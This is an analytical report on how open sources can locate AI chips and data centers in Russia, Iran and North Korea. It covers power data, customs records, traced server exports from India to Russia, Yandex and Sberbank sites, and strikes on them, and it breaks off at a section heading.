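More detailed measurements might help separate AI training from mining. Newkirk and colleagues found characteristic fluctuations in power when servers trained transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. Recording them would require a meter close to the site, because hourly grid data would average out rapid changes. An operator could also smooth them with batteries. Demand at a data center that answers users' questions may instead rise and fall with the working day, so a varying load doesn't rule out AI.

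Foreign observers would rarely get customer records from Russia, Iran or North Korea, because they would need the utility's cooperation. Those records would also omit an operator who generates power on site. Power data is therefore most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious in satellite images. Chillers on an ordinary-looking warehouse are a weak clue, but if the warehouse also draws 50 megawatts day and night, analysts can rule out storage and focus on whether it is a data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

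## Procurement and trade records: where the hardware went

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no factories that can make a chip comparable to an H100, so they get almost all their advanced AI hardware from abroad. When it crosses a border, someone normally has to declare it to customs. Customs records can show what kind of chips a country received and roughly how many, which satellite images can't, but the records seldom show which building the chips went to.

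### From a product code to an address

Customs forms classify goods with Harmonized System codes, whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a report from a trade data site, uses code 8542.31 (processors and controllers) as a stand-in for AI chips and 8471.80 (miscellaneous computer equipment) as a stand-in for servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that such codes also cover ordinary processors and computers and can't isolate AI accelerators. A rise in value may reflect higher prices rather than more machines.

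The customs declaration for a single shipment usually names the sender and the recipient and gives the quantity, value and country of origin. A free-text description may include the exact model. Some countries release or sell these declarations, and companies such as ImportGenius collect them in searchable databases.

When a country hides its imports, analysts can reconstruct them from its trading partners' export records, known as mirror trade data. This works well for direct trade, but if goods pass through a third country, the first exporter may record only that country as the destination.

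Other records help at the two ends of the supply chain. Public bodies often have to publish a tender when they buy equipment, and it may give the specification and delivery address. Company registers list directors and registered offices. Court filings can include invoices and emails that no public database holds. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could also require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. Governments could then compare these reports with customs data, although buyers could use shell companies to hide their purchases.

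Analysts connect these records by matching company names, tax numbers, product models, quantities and dates.

| Step | Typical record | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | National trade statistics | The code also covers ordinary computers |
| Seller | Export declaration | The manufacturer sold to a distributor and may not know the final buyer |
| Intermediary | A third country's import and export declarations | The model and dates match, but there are no serial numbers |
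| Importer | Shipment record, company register | The importer is a trading company that resells the goods |
| Installation address | Tender, permit, court filing | Often no public record exists |

The chain usually breaks between the importer and the installation address, because a sale within a country needs no customs declaration.

### 1,111 servers from India to Russia

In a Bloomberg investigation, *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used data from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD. They found that Shreya, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server. TechSpot gives an average price of $260,000, so the $300 million total is probably rounded up.

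Each XE9680 holds eight AI chips. The 998 servers with available specifications all contained H100s, for a total of 7,984 chips. The other 113 servers may have contained H100s or AMD chips. Even if all the servers went to one data center, it would probably have been slightly below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size above which satellites are thought to detect data centers reliably.

The servers' route can be traced back to Malaysia. Shipping documents for at least 834 of them listed it as the country of origin, and Indian records show 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from there between March and August. The two sets of records are linked only by model, origin and dates. If all 1,111 servers came from the Malaysian deliveries, the other 296 stayed in India, went elsewhere or left after August. The country of origin doesn't identify the company that bought the servers from Dell, which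 said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022.

Shreya was founded in Moscow in 1995 and sold Russia about $22 million worth of pharmaceuticals between January 2022 and August 2024, according to *NVIDIA AI chips are ending up in Russia via India*. Its server exports in five months were worth almost 14 times as much. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* adds that Shreya borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank, between 2011 and 2013. These corporate records suggest long-standing business ties with Russia, but they don't show who ordered the servers.

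Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC, imported the servers. The companies could have sold them to a bank, a cloud company or a military institute, or divided them among many customers. The trade data listed the chips, the seller and the importers, but not the data center.

The exports were legal in India, so Shreya had little reason to disguise the goods, which probably helps explain why the records are so detailed. A company smuggling servers out of a country with export controls would be more likely to falsify the description or product code.

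The Reporters' Collective's *Indian Traders Saw a War and Cashed In* describes a similar investigation of aircraft parts. Reporters used customs records to trace more than 700 cargoes, worth over $50 million in total, from Western companies through India to airlines. Servers are harder to trace to their users after import because almost any data center can use them, while airlines operate the planes themselves.

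### Russian records since 2022

Russia's trade statistics have been much less useful since April 2022, when the Federal Customs Service stopped publishing detailed figures. It resumed publication in 2023 but released only totals for broad groups of goods, which would combine AI servers with pumps and washing machines. Analysts therefore rely on other countries' records and on commercial databases of individual shipments.

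The Bloomberg investigation shows that records naming Russian importers were still available in 2024. The aircraft investigation, published three years into the full-scale invasion, also used customs data. The same databases may no longer be complete in 2026, because any government along the route can stop releasing data or remove company names. Indian records also cover only part of the trade. Lin and colleagues describe India as Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China.

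Russian tenders could supply the missing address, but the most likely buyers can now keep theirs private. In March 2022 the government allowed state customers under sanctions to leave purchases and the names of suppliers off the public procurement website. Private companies generally don't have to publish tenders. Universities and regional agencies that aren't under sanctions are therefore more promising sources, but they probably buy far fewer AI chips than the largest banks and cloud companies.

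The company register can still provide leads on an importer such as Main Chain. It may show that the importer's director also runs a data center company, or that the two companies share an office. A shared address alone is weak evidence, because hundreds of small companies may register at the same office building.

### Iranian contracts and prosecutions

Leaked documents can reveal more about Iranian purchases than official statistics. In 2012 Reuters reported on a 907-page packing list from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE for a contract with TCI, the Iranian telephone company. The list included American hardware and software despite US sanctions. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to export American goods to Iran illegally. Prosecutors valued the goods shipped between 2010 and 2016 at about $32 million.

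The packing list identified the customer, and the prosecution established how ZTE had evaded the sanctions. But the guilty plea came five years after the press report, and the equipment was for telecommunications rather than AI. Prosecutions also tend to involve suppliers that American courts can reach, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much hardware Iran has imported.

In an older case, the customer disclosed the hardware and its location, but the supplier was unknown. In 2007 a computing center at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran announced that it had built a supercomputer with 216 AMD processor cores. AMD said it had not authorised any shipments to Iran.

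Iranian public bodies also buy equipment through an electronic procurement system, SETAD. A university's tender for AI servers would show what the university wanted and probably where it wanted them installed. But under sanctions, the supplier might deliver older equipment or nothing at all. An analyst would need a delivery record, a photograph or a later paper to confirm the purchase.

Trade records are also less likely to reveal older chips. Wasil and colleagues list using older chips and making chips domestically as ways to evade customs monitoring. Many ordinary businesses buy older processors, and consumer graphics cards can arrive in small parcels. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis.

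### Sanctions monitoring in North Korea

A customs record of a server shipment to North Korea would normally be evidence of a sanctions violation. UN Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, bans exports to North Korea under chapters 84 and 85 of the Harmonized System, which include computers and chips. Exporters therefore have a strong reason to disguise the goods or avoid customs. An absence of servers in Chinese export statistics, the obvious source of mirror data, would be weak evidence that North Korea had received none.

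From 2009 to April 2024, a Panel of Experts investigated violations of UN sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. It could ask governments and companies for documents, although they didn't always answer. The panel ended after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN.

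The new team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad. Neither was meant to catalogue computing hardware, so an AI cluster could exist without appearing in them. The team also doesn't include China or Russia, the countries large shipments would most likely pass through.

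### Papers that name their hardware

Researchers often state in their papers which chips they used in an experiment, and sometimes how many. These papers can confirm that hardware reached a country even when no import record is available. A 2024 study by Hyuk Kim, published by 38 North, used open sources to examine North Korean AI research. It described work on nuclear reactor safety and war games, as well as collaboration with scientists in China. Because of that collaboration, the chips mentioned in a paper may be in a co-author's laboratory in China rather than in North Korea.

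Many AI developers don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, searching model descriptions, code pages and papers for chip names and related software. The only notable laboratory it found that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips was the Chinese company Zhipu AI. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but its model descriptions and technical reports don't mention it.

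A count of papers is also a poor measure of the number of chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions of AI chips in research papers for 2026, 91 percent of them mentions of Nvidia products. A small cluster that serves hundreds of students could appear in more papers than a huge one that trains a company's secret model.

### Counting errors and false customers

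The Indian case shows how the same hardware can appear more than once in trade data. India imported 1,407 servers from Malaysia, and Shreya exported 1,111 to Russia. Adding the two figures would give 2,518, although there may have been only 1,407 servers. An analyst who used only Malaysian export statistics might instead place all of them in India and none in Russia.

Buyers can also lie about the end user, the organisation that is supposed to use the hardware. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. The missing chips may have gone to China. Comparing purchases with an inventory can expose such a discrepancy, but someone has to count the chips inside the data centers.

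Through its Blue Lantern program, the US government already checks the end users of some defense exports before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar system for AI hardware. A check after delivery works only if inspectors can visit the site, and the owner could still move the servers after the inspectors leave.

Even prosecutors may not know the full scale of a diversion. A 2026 US indictment accuses several employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of sending Nvidia servers to China. According to Epoch AI, the servers were worth "at least $500 million and possibly up to $2.5 billion".

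Delays make all these records less useful for finding hardware soon after it arrives. The OEC report appeared in March 2026, but its latest data were from 2023. Bloomberg was much quicker, reporting in late October 2024 on shipments that continued until August. Hardware can also clear customs before the cluster it is meant for starts running. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, typically took about three months to put new chips into operation in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. An importer in Russia might take longer if it still had to find a customer.

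### Why the missing chips are only an upper limit

Researchers can subtract the AI chips with known owners from the world's total supply instead of following individual shipments. In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips are traced, which leaves 4.5 million. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

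The paper's 20.2 million "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million, close to the paper's figure.

"Traced" also has a looser meaning here than in the Indian case. Epoch AI estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, mainly from their revenue and average prices, and divides the total among buyers. It doesn't follow serial numbers. For Nvidia's largest customers, it combines Nvidia's statements about its revenue with analysts' estimates and checks the result against the customers' spending on equipment. This method can give a good estimate of Microsoft's total, but it can't show whether a particular server stayed with Microsoft.

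Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million chips could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster could be that large only if a single operator owned all the untraced chips and put them in one place.

Most of the owners in the 3.36 million remainder probably aren't hiding anything, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of hidden chips. Epoch AI has no complete list of these owners. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, and probably many government-backed projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Tesla, which Epoch AI's charts also place under "Other", disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents of its own in 2025. Some chips may still be in transit or waiting for a data center to open.

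The upper limit also depends on whether Epoch AI assigned the other chips correctly. If a known cloud company secretly resold some of its servers, those servers would still count as traced. When estimating smuggling to China, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's largest customers did not do this. It also has no separate category for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Estimates of chip smuggling to China show how large such uncertainties can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is an estimate of undocumented smuggling.

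Accounting mistakes can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted under both Oracle and "Other" until 15 April, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The H100s confirmed in the Indian shipments would make up only 0.04 percent of a total of 20.2 million, so the error was about 125 times the size of the shipments. Global accounting may put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is far too coarse to reveal one built with those servers.

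The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of the five largest American owners at 71 percent at the end of 2025, the last quarter in its ownership data. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI chips*. The 20.2 million figure is therefore well out of date, and the number of chips without a named owner has probably changed too.

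In October 2026 Epoch AI also published an estimate of where the chips are, based on customs records. It found that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined, including Europe and the Gulf states. Russia, Iran and North Korea must together have less than that, but the published summary doesn't give a figure for any of them.

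*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments should track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, and operators might be able to train one model across many smaller sites. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site, or new chips could report their own location. Neither approach would locate the H100s already in Russia unless their owners declared them or someone found the buildings that house them.

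### Renting computers abroad

A developer can use chips without importing them by renting computers in another country and connecting over the internet. Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips this way, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026.

Ownership data also misses these users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented computers to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so an analyst looking only at ownership would greatly underestimate their computing power. xAI likewise trained Grok 2 on chips owned by Oracle.

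A Russian or Iranian developer could rent cloud computers through a front company in a third country, and North Korean IT workers abroad could open accounts under false names. The useful records would be the cloud company's contracts, payments and login data. A false name could hide the real user from the cloud company, but the company would still know which machines it had rented out and where they were.

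## What is known about data centers in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Outsiders know quite a lot about the largest data centers of Russia's technology companies, little about Iran's and almost nothing about North Korea's. Operators have declared some of these facts, outsiders have confirmed others with images or measurements, and analysts have inferred the rest.

*Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, describes how Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers, one belonging to Sberbank and one belonging to the social network VKontakte in October 2026. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on its own data centers. The strikes improved the evidence on Russia because operators had to confirm sites and outages that they would normally have little reason to discuss, and outside monitors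 could see what changed when a known building failed.

### Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud service. It reports five data centers and about 150,000 servers on its infrastructure page. Fakty ICTV's *Сколько дата-центров у Яндекса* (2026) places the five in Vladimir, Sasovo, Kaluga, Mytishchi and Ivanteevka. The Associated Press counts six, probably because it counts Yandex's second building in Vladimir separately. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» запустит новый дата-центр во Владимирской области* (2025) called that building the company's sixth data center when Yandex announced it.

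Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is also one of the country's two leading AI developers. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) lists the bank's data centers as Southern Port in Moscow, the Skolkovo innovation center, and Balakovo on the Volga, where construction began in 2021. The table shows both developers' sites that have a publicly known capacity or AI computer, plus one site owned by the mobile operator MTS.

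| Site | Capacity | AI hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaluga (Yandex) | 63 MW, over 3,800 racks | Not public | Yandex declared the site and the damage |
| Vladimir, new building (Yandex) | 40 MW, 2,800 racks | Not public | Yandex declared the project and its power |
| Vladimir, older building (Yandex) | Not public | Galushkin, until October 2026 | Yandex declared the city and the computer |
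| Sasovo (Yandex) | 12 MW, about 1,500 racks | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, until October 2026 | Yandex declared the hardware, images confirm the building, the rack count is inferred |
| Balakovo (Sberbank) | Up to 82 MW, about 3,000 racks when finished | Supercomputer planned for 2027 | Sberbank declared the site, photos suggest damage |
| Skolkovo (Sberbank) | Not public | Christofari and Christofari Neo | Press reports place the computers there |
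| Lytkarino (MTS) | Not public | GROM | Press reports |

The press has described three of these sites as the largest. Yandex used to call Sasovo its largest data center, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Kaluga, which opened in 2023 and covers about 130,000 square meters, has since overtaken it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Balakovo would be larger than either by power, but it isn't finished.

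Balakovo is also the clearest Russian example of a data center beside a power station. It stands next to a nuclear plant and a hydroelectric plant, and Daily Sabah's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the nuclear plant supplies it. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) gives its area as 55,000 square meters, while The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* gives 60,000. Mediasat puts the cost at 30 billion rubles, but UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank* puts it at 122.2 billion. The lower figure may leave out the equipment.

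After drones struck Balakovo on 14 October, Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its systems were working normally. Photos from the scene suggest damage to the building. Both can be true, because the data center was still under construction and may have had few systems running.

Russian state agencies also have data centers, but much less is public about them. Drones damaged one belonging to the finance ministry later in October. Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state* reports that the data center held tax databases, but doesn't give its size. The article also reports that President Putin ordered the digital ministry to inventory the capacity and floor space of every privately owned data center.

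### How much AI computing the published supercomputers contain

Yandex declared its three supercomputers in 2021, when they entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that ranks supercomputers by their speed at solving a large system of equations. Yandex's *Supercomputers* page gives the fastest, Chervonenkis, 199 servers with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips and a speed of 21.53 petaflops (21.53 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). The other two use A100s as well, and reach 16.02 and 12.81 petaflops. If their speed per chip is similar, the number of chips in all three is about

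1,592 × (21.53 + 16.02 + 12.81) ÷ 21.53 ≈ 3,700

Each A100 is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so Yandex's three supercomputers together amount to roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. Sberbank's Christofari Neo also uses A100s and ranked 167th, below the slowest Yandex machine at 161st, so it would add at most about 300 more.

The servers that India exported to Russia in 2024 held at least 7,984 H100s, with more than six times the computing power of the three Yandex machines. None of the four published supercomputers can account for these chips, since all of them were running on A100s years earlier. The best documented AI computers in Russia therefore probably provide a small part of the country's AI computing power.

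A Sberbank executive estimates that Russian models trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months. Sberbank has a reason to understate the gap, but if the estimate is even roughly right, Sberbank and Yandex probably train on more than a few thousand chips from 2020. According to CNews, a Yandex executive told Forbes in September 2026 that the company's traffic falls about tenfold at night, when software automatically switches some of the idle servers to training. Because the same servers do both jobs, a steady load around the clock at a Yandex site could come from answering users' requests by day and training models at night, and a visitor at noon might see no training.

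Moscow State University announced its supercomputer as the "world's second or third most powerful". T-invariant's *Computer science* says the machine is classified and reports that the university bought components through a Chinese firm trading on AliExpress. The claimed rank remains unverified because the machine's details are secret. An earlier article, T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024), reports that all four laboratories of the university's AI institute work on technology with both civilian and military uses. Foreign governments would be more interested in such a computer than in a bank's, but it is much harder to document.

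### Racks, megawatts and chips in the national totals

Estimates for the whole of Russia are in racks or megawatts. IXcellerate, one of the largest operators, reports in *Russian data center market* (2025) that the consultancy iKS-Consulting expected commercial data centers to have 85,800 rack spaces by the end of 2025. Commercial sites, which rent out space, make up only about a quarter of the Russian market, according to an industry representative quoted in Vedomosti. Companies such as banks own the rest for their own use.

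These figures allow a rough check on the estimate of 1.8 gigawatts for all Russian data centers at the start of 2026. A quarter of that is 450 megawatts, and

450,000 kilowatts ÷ 85,800 racks ≈ 5.2 kilowatts per rack

This is plausible for ordinary servers, so the two estimates are compatible, although the "quarter" may refer to something other than power. An average rack like this couldn't supply even one eight-chip H100 server, which is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. The newer sites have more power per rack. Dividing total power by the number of racks gives about 14 kilowatts for the new Vladimir building, 17 for Kaluga and 27 for Balakovo.

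Rack counts are a poor measure of AI capacity. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the 1,111 servers from India would need about 11 megawatts, nearly the whole estimated capacity of Sasovo. But at four servers to a rack, they would fill only about 280 racks, or 0.3 percent of the commercial total.

Power is a better guide, but it still leaves a wide range. The plan for Balakovo includes up to 120,000 servers. Sharing 82 megawatts among that many leaves less than 0.7 kilowatts per server, so most of them must be ordinary machines for banking and government services. If Sberbank filled the building with H100s instead, and the 82 megawatts include cooling, it could run about 40,000 of them. The outcome depends on which chips Sberbank can buy. Its chief executive, German Gref, complained in September 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex both struggled to get modern chips, and Sberbank is negotiating with Chinese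 manufacturers.

Market-research firms also publish national figures, with less explanation. ASDReports' *The Russia Data Center Market* forecasts 1,516 megawatts and 216,571 racks by 2029. Arizton's *Russia Data Center Market* (2026) gives a "market size" of 138 megawatts for 2031. Kaluga and Balakovo alone would exceed that, with a combined 145 megawatts. Arizton may be counting only the capacity that operators add in one year, but without a definition of "market size", the figure can't be used to estimate how much capacity Russia has.

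### Iran

Iran's networks are better documented than its data centers. Routing data and scans identify operators such as TIC, TCI and ArvanCloud, but they don't show how much power a data center can draw or how many AI chips it holds. The closest equivalent to the Yandex declarations is Amirkabir University's 2007 announcement of a supercomputer whose computing power would be negligible today.

During the 2026 war, strikes reportedly hit two data centers in Tehran. W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, relays media reports that one belonged to Bank Sepah, a large state bank that reportedly pays the salaries of military personnel. Asia Society's *Iran Is Hitting Data Centers* calls the target the bank's "digital security center", which could mean a data center, an office for staff who monitor attacks, or both. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data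 Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026) says only that American or Israeli forces "reportedly" hit an Iranian data center in Tehran in March.

The second report, Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*, describes the target at Sharif University of Technology as a data center that supports Iran's AI work. The university's president condemned the damage in a video he recorded at the site. He was in a position to know what the building contained, and his presence there makes some damage very likely. But he also had reason to stress the university's civilian purpose, and his statement does not establish what hardware was inside or how much of it survived.

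Neither report comes with a satellite image of the damage. By contrast, Egypt Independent (2026) reports that when Iran attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain, satellite images showed extensive damage and Amazon's public status page recorded the disruption. The same article counts only one American attack on an Iranian data center. That count may leave out Sharif or treat it as an Israeli strike, and there is no agreed list to check it against.

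| Reported target | Official claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Sepah, Tehran | None in the accounts above, which rely on media reports | No published image of the damage in those accounts |
| Sharif University, Tehran | University president confirmed damage | His video from the site, no satellite image |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Amazon's status page showed a disruption | Satellite images of extensive damage |

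Network data couldn't fill the gap, because Iran had shut down its international connections on 28 February. In Madory's records, less than 1 percent of normal traffic remained. This remaining traffic fell noticeably on 2 and 5 March, but neither date matches the reports about Bank Sepah. A university server that was already unreachable from abroad at the end of February would show no change in outside measurements when a missile struck it.

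### North Korea

No building in North Korea is publicly known to be a data center. 38 North's 2026 study of the country's telecommunications covers the fiber backbone, the mobile network and the domestic intranet in some detail but doesn't name one. 38 North's analysts have monitored the country by satellite since 2011, and the Stimson Center's *38 North Satellite Imagery Analysis* lists telecommunications and digital surveillance networks among their subjects. A web search in English also found no data center, but it could easily have missed reports that South Korean institutes publish only in Korean, or articles in the subscription archive of the specialist site NK News.

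North Korea must have server rooms, because its digital services need computers to keep accounts, check identities and store video. 38 North describes an electronic wallet, Samhung, which started in Pyongyang around 2022 and began spreading to other areas around 2024. Smartphone users can order goods for delivery, a government app offers medicine, and most services require a national data network ID to sign on. Universities stream courses to students across the country. These services don't show where the computers are, and they may fill only a few rooms in ministries and universities.

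The absence of a known site proves little, as the search for North Korea's uranium enrichment plants shows. Foreign governments have looked for these plants far harder than anyone has looked for data centers, but the Kangson plant near Pyongyang did not become public until May 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Facilities* describes photos in North Korean state media as consistent with an enrichment plant there, but still calls that conclusion unverified.

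Kangson's main building measures about 50 by 115 meters, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Weapons, Yongbyon*. Its footprint of about 5,750 square meters is nearly three times the floor area a 10-megawatt data center might need. Analysts could measure the building to within a few meters but had to infer its purpose. They might already have images of an AI cluster of the same size and have recorded it as a factory or a military warehouse.

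The lack of a known site is better evidence against a very large data center than against a small one. A campus like Kaluga would need heavy power lines and years of construction, and someone at 38 North would probably notice the work, even if its purpose was unclear. The lack of reports is hardly evidence against a cluster of a few hundred chips.

### Sasovo as a test of the methods

In 2021 Yandex said that its supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in its data center in Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region. Their location was therefore already public when drones struck the site on the night of 7 to 8 October 2026. Yandex later confirmed that the data center was seriously damaged and had stopped operating. Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that by 11 October drones had also disabled part of the company's Kaluga data center and shut down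 the one in Vladimir.

Routing data failed the test almost completely. Yandex has one autonomous system for its search engine (AS13238) and another for its cloud (AS200350), and neither corresponds to a single building. When the Sasovo and Vladimir data centers went offline, Yandex's network kept announcing the cloud's addresses to the rest of the internet, according to IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #1*.

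Active probing did much better. The share of Yandex Cloud addresses that answered IPinfo's checks fell to about 30 percent of normal. Traffic fell even further. On 11 October, it was 99 percent below normal on the search network and 90 percent below on the cloud, according to Cloudflare figures in *След ударите по „Яндекс“ руските ботове не спряха работа* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

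These measurements showed that a large part of Yandex's computing had failed, but not where it was. Yandex's own reports made it possible to link the failures to a building. Its cloud is divided into "availability zones", groups of equipment with separate power supplies, and customers choose which zone to use. Yandex reported power problems in the zone ru-central1-b from 1:31 a.m. Moscow time on 8 October, the night of the fire in Sasovo. Three days later it reported a power failure in ru-central1-a, which Fakti.bg's *Drone attack causes Yandex outage in Vladimir* places in the Vladimir data center. An observer who had rented a server in each zone beforehand and noted the addresses could have matched many of those addresses to the two towns.

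In a similar but smaller case, VK, the owner of VKontakte, reported a strike on a data center near St Petersburg on 18 October. The number of responding addresses on one of VK's networks fell to about two thirds of normal, while its other network was unaffected. A company's sites are easier to map when they are divided between autonomous systems than when they are all in the same one.

Satellite images confirmed the building in Sasovo and the damage to it. UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia* describes images from the American company Planet Labs that show fire damage to the roof. Obozrevatel's *Пробита крыша и следы пожара* compares an Airbus image from 12 October with one from a year earlier and finds damage to about a third of the building, including what look like holes through the roof. The article calculates its estimate of 1,500 racks from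 a stated capacity of 12 megawatts and an assumed typical power of 8 kilowatts per rack, not from the images.

Without the declaration, the building would have been hard to find in an image search. It stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant with workshops and a foundry, where an analyst would have expected large roofs and a strong power supply anyway. After the strike, the Kyiv Independent could not tell whether the target was the plant or the data center. Yandex also cools its servers with outside air. The new Vladimir building does this all year, with a planned average PUE of 1.1, so a building like it may have few rooftop chillers to count.

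It is less certain what import records would have added. Yandex started the two Sasovo computers in December 2020 and June 2021, before Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so databases covering those years might well include shipments of A100s. At best, the records would have given the chip model, the number of chips and the importer. Yandex had already published the model and number, and the importer's registered office would not have led to a machine-tool plant in Ryazan region.

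None of the methods revealed what the computers in Sasovo were doing. A drop in bot traffic from Yandex's network doesn't prove that the strikes silenced Russian troll farms, although a chart of the drop spread online as proof and President Zelensky made a similar connection. Of the requests from the search network, 99.5 percent were automated to begin with, and in a sample that Cloudflare examined, 78.1 percent came from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Cloudflare also says in its report, which *Après les frappes ukrainiennes contre les centres de données de Yandex* reproduces in French, that it can't see where the accounts that post on social media are hosted.

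Cloudflare found some hostile traffic in the cloud network, such as scans for security flaws, and could follow part of it after the strikes. One customer, a gambling business, saw malicious requests from Yandex Cloud drop to zero and the same activity return from other Russian hosting companies. Requests from Russian bots to gambling sites overall rose slightly over the week, from 167.7 million to 170.1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches*. The bot operators had moved their software to other data centers.

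It was equally hard to establish from outside whether the supercomputers were damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports T-invariant's conclusion that soot had entered the servers with the cooling air, that cleaning them could take up to half a year, and that replacing the A100s would take years. Later in October, Yandex announced that all three computers were undamaged and that it had already moved them. The satellite images are compatible with both accounts, since two thirds of the Sasovo building looked intact. Yandex knows what condition the computers are in, but it has customers and investors to reassure. T-invariant inferred the damage from the design of the cooling system.

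Yandex says it has moved three supercomputers, the best documented AI computers in Russia, to new sites whose locations it has not disclosed, according to Life.ru's *«Яндекс» перевёз три суперкомпьютера на новые площадки после атак на дата-центры* (2026). If its account is right, the move took about three weeks at most. The three will run at separate sites. Chervonenkis, the largest, needs perhaps 1.4 megawatts, assuming 0.9 kilowatts per installed chip, so it could fit into a rented hall in an existing commercial data center. That would require no construction visible to satellites and add no new address block to the routing tables.

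## Could these methods find a dangerous AI system?

Suppose a government has good reason to believe that a dangerous AI system is running somewhere in Russia, Iran or North Korea. To find it in time for the government to act, analysts have to notice the facility, recognise it as an AI site, and link it to the system.

### Four steps that all have to succeed

In North Korea, the search might well fail at the first step, because nobody has publicly identified a data center there. If Yandex had not declared its data center in Sasovo, analysts could easily have mistaken the building for part of the machine-tool plant around it. The third step can fail even at a well-studied site. Epoch AI has examined Google's Omaha site in detail but still marks its user as speculative, and 404 Media quotes the institute's warning that even a perfect analysis may not reveal who uses a data center. The methods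 can also be slow. Bloomberg did not name the importers of the AI servers that India exported to Russia in 2024 until about two months after the last shipment it had traced.

The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

P(success) = P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(linked) × P(in time)

Multiplying invented values of 90, 70, 30 and 50 percent gives about 9 percent. If satellite images revealed every facility, the result would rise only to 10.5 percent, while doubling the chance of linking the facility to the system would double the result to 19 percent. But most open-source methods help with noticing and recognising facilities. Routing data can lead to an operator, but the operator may not know what its customers are running.

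Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state wanting to cheat on a treaty will choose the violation the other side is least likely to detect, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. A search that depends on four successive steps is normally less reliable than its weakest step, because the other three can fail too.

### How small a facility can be

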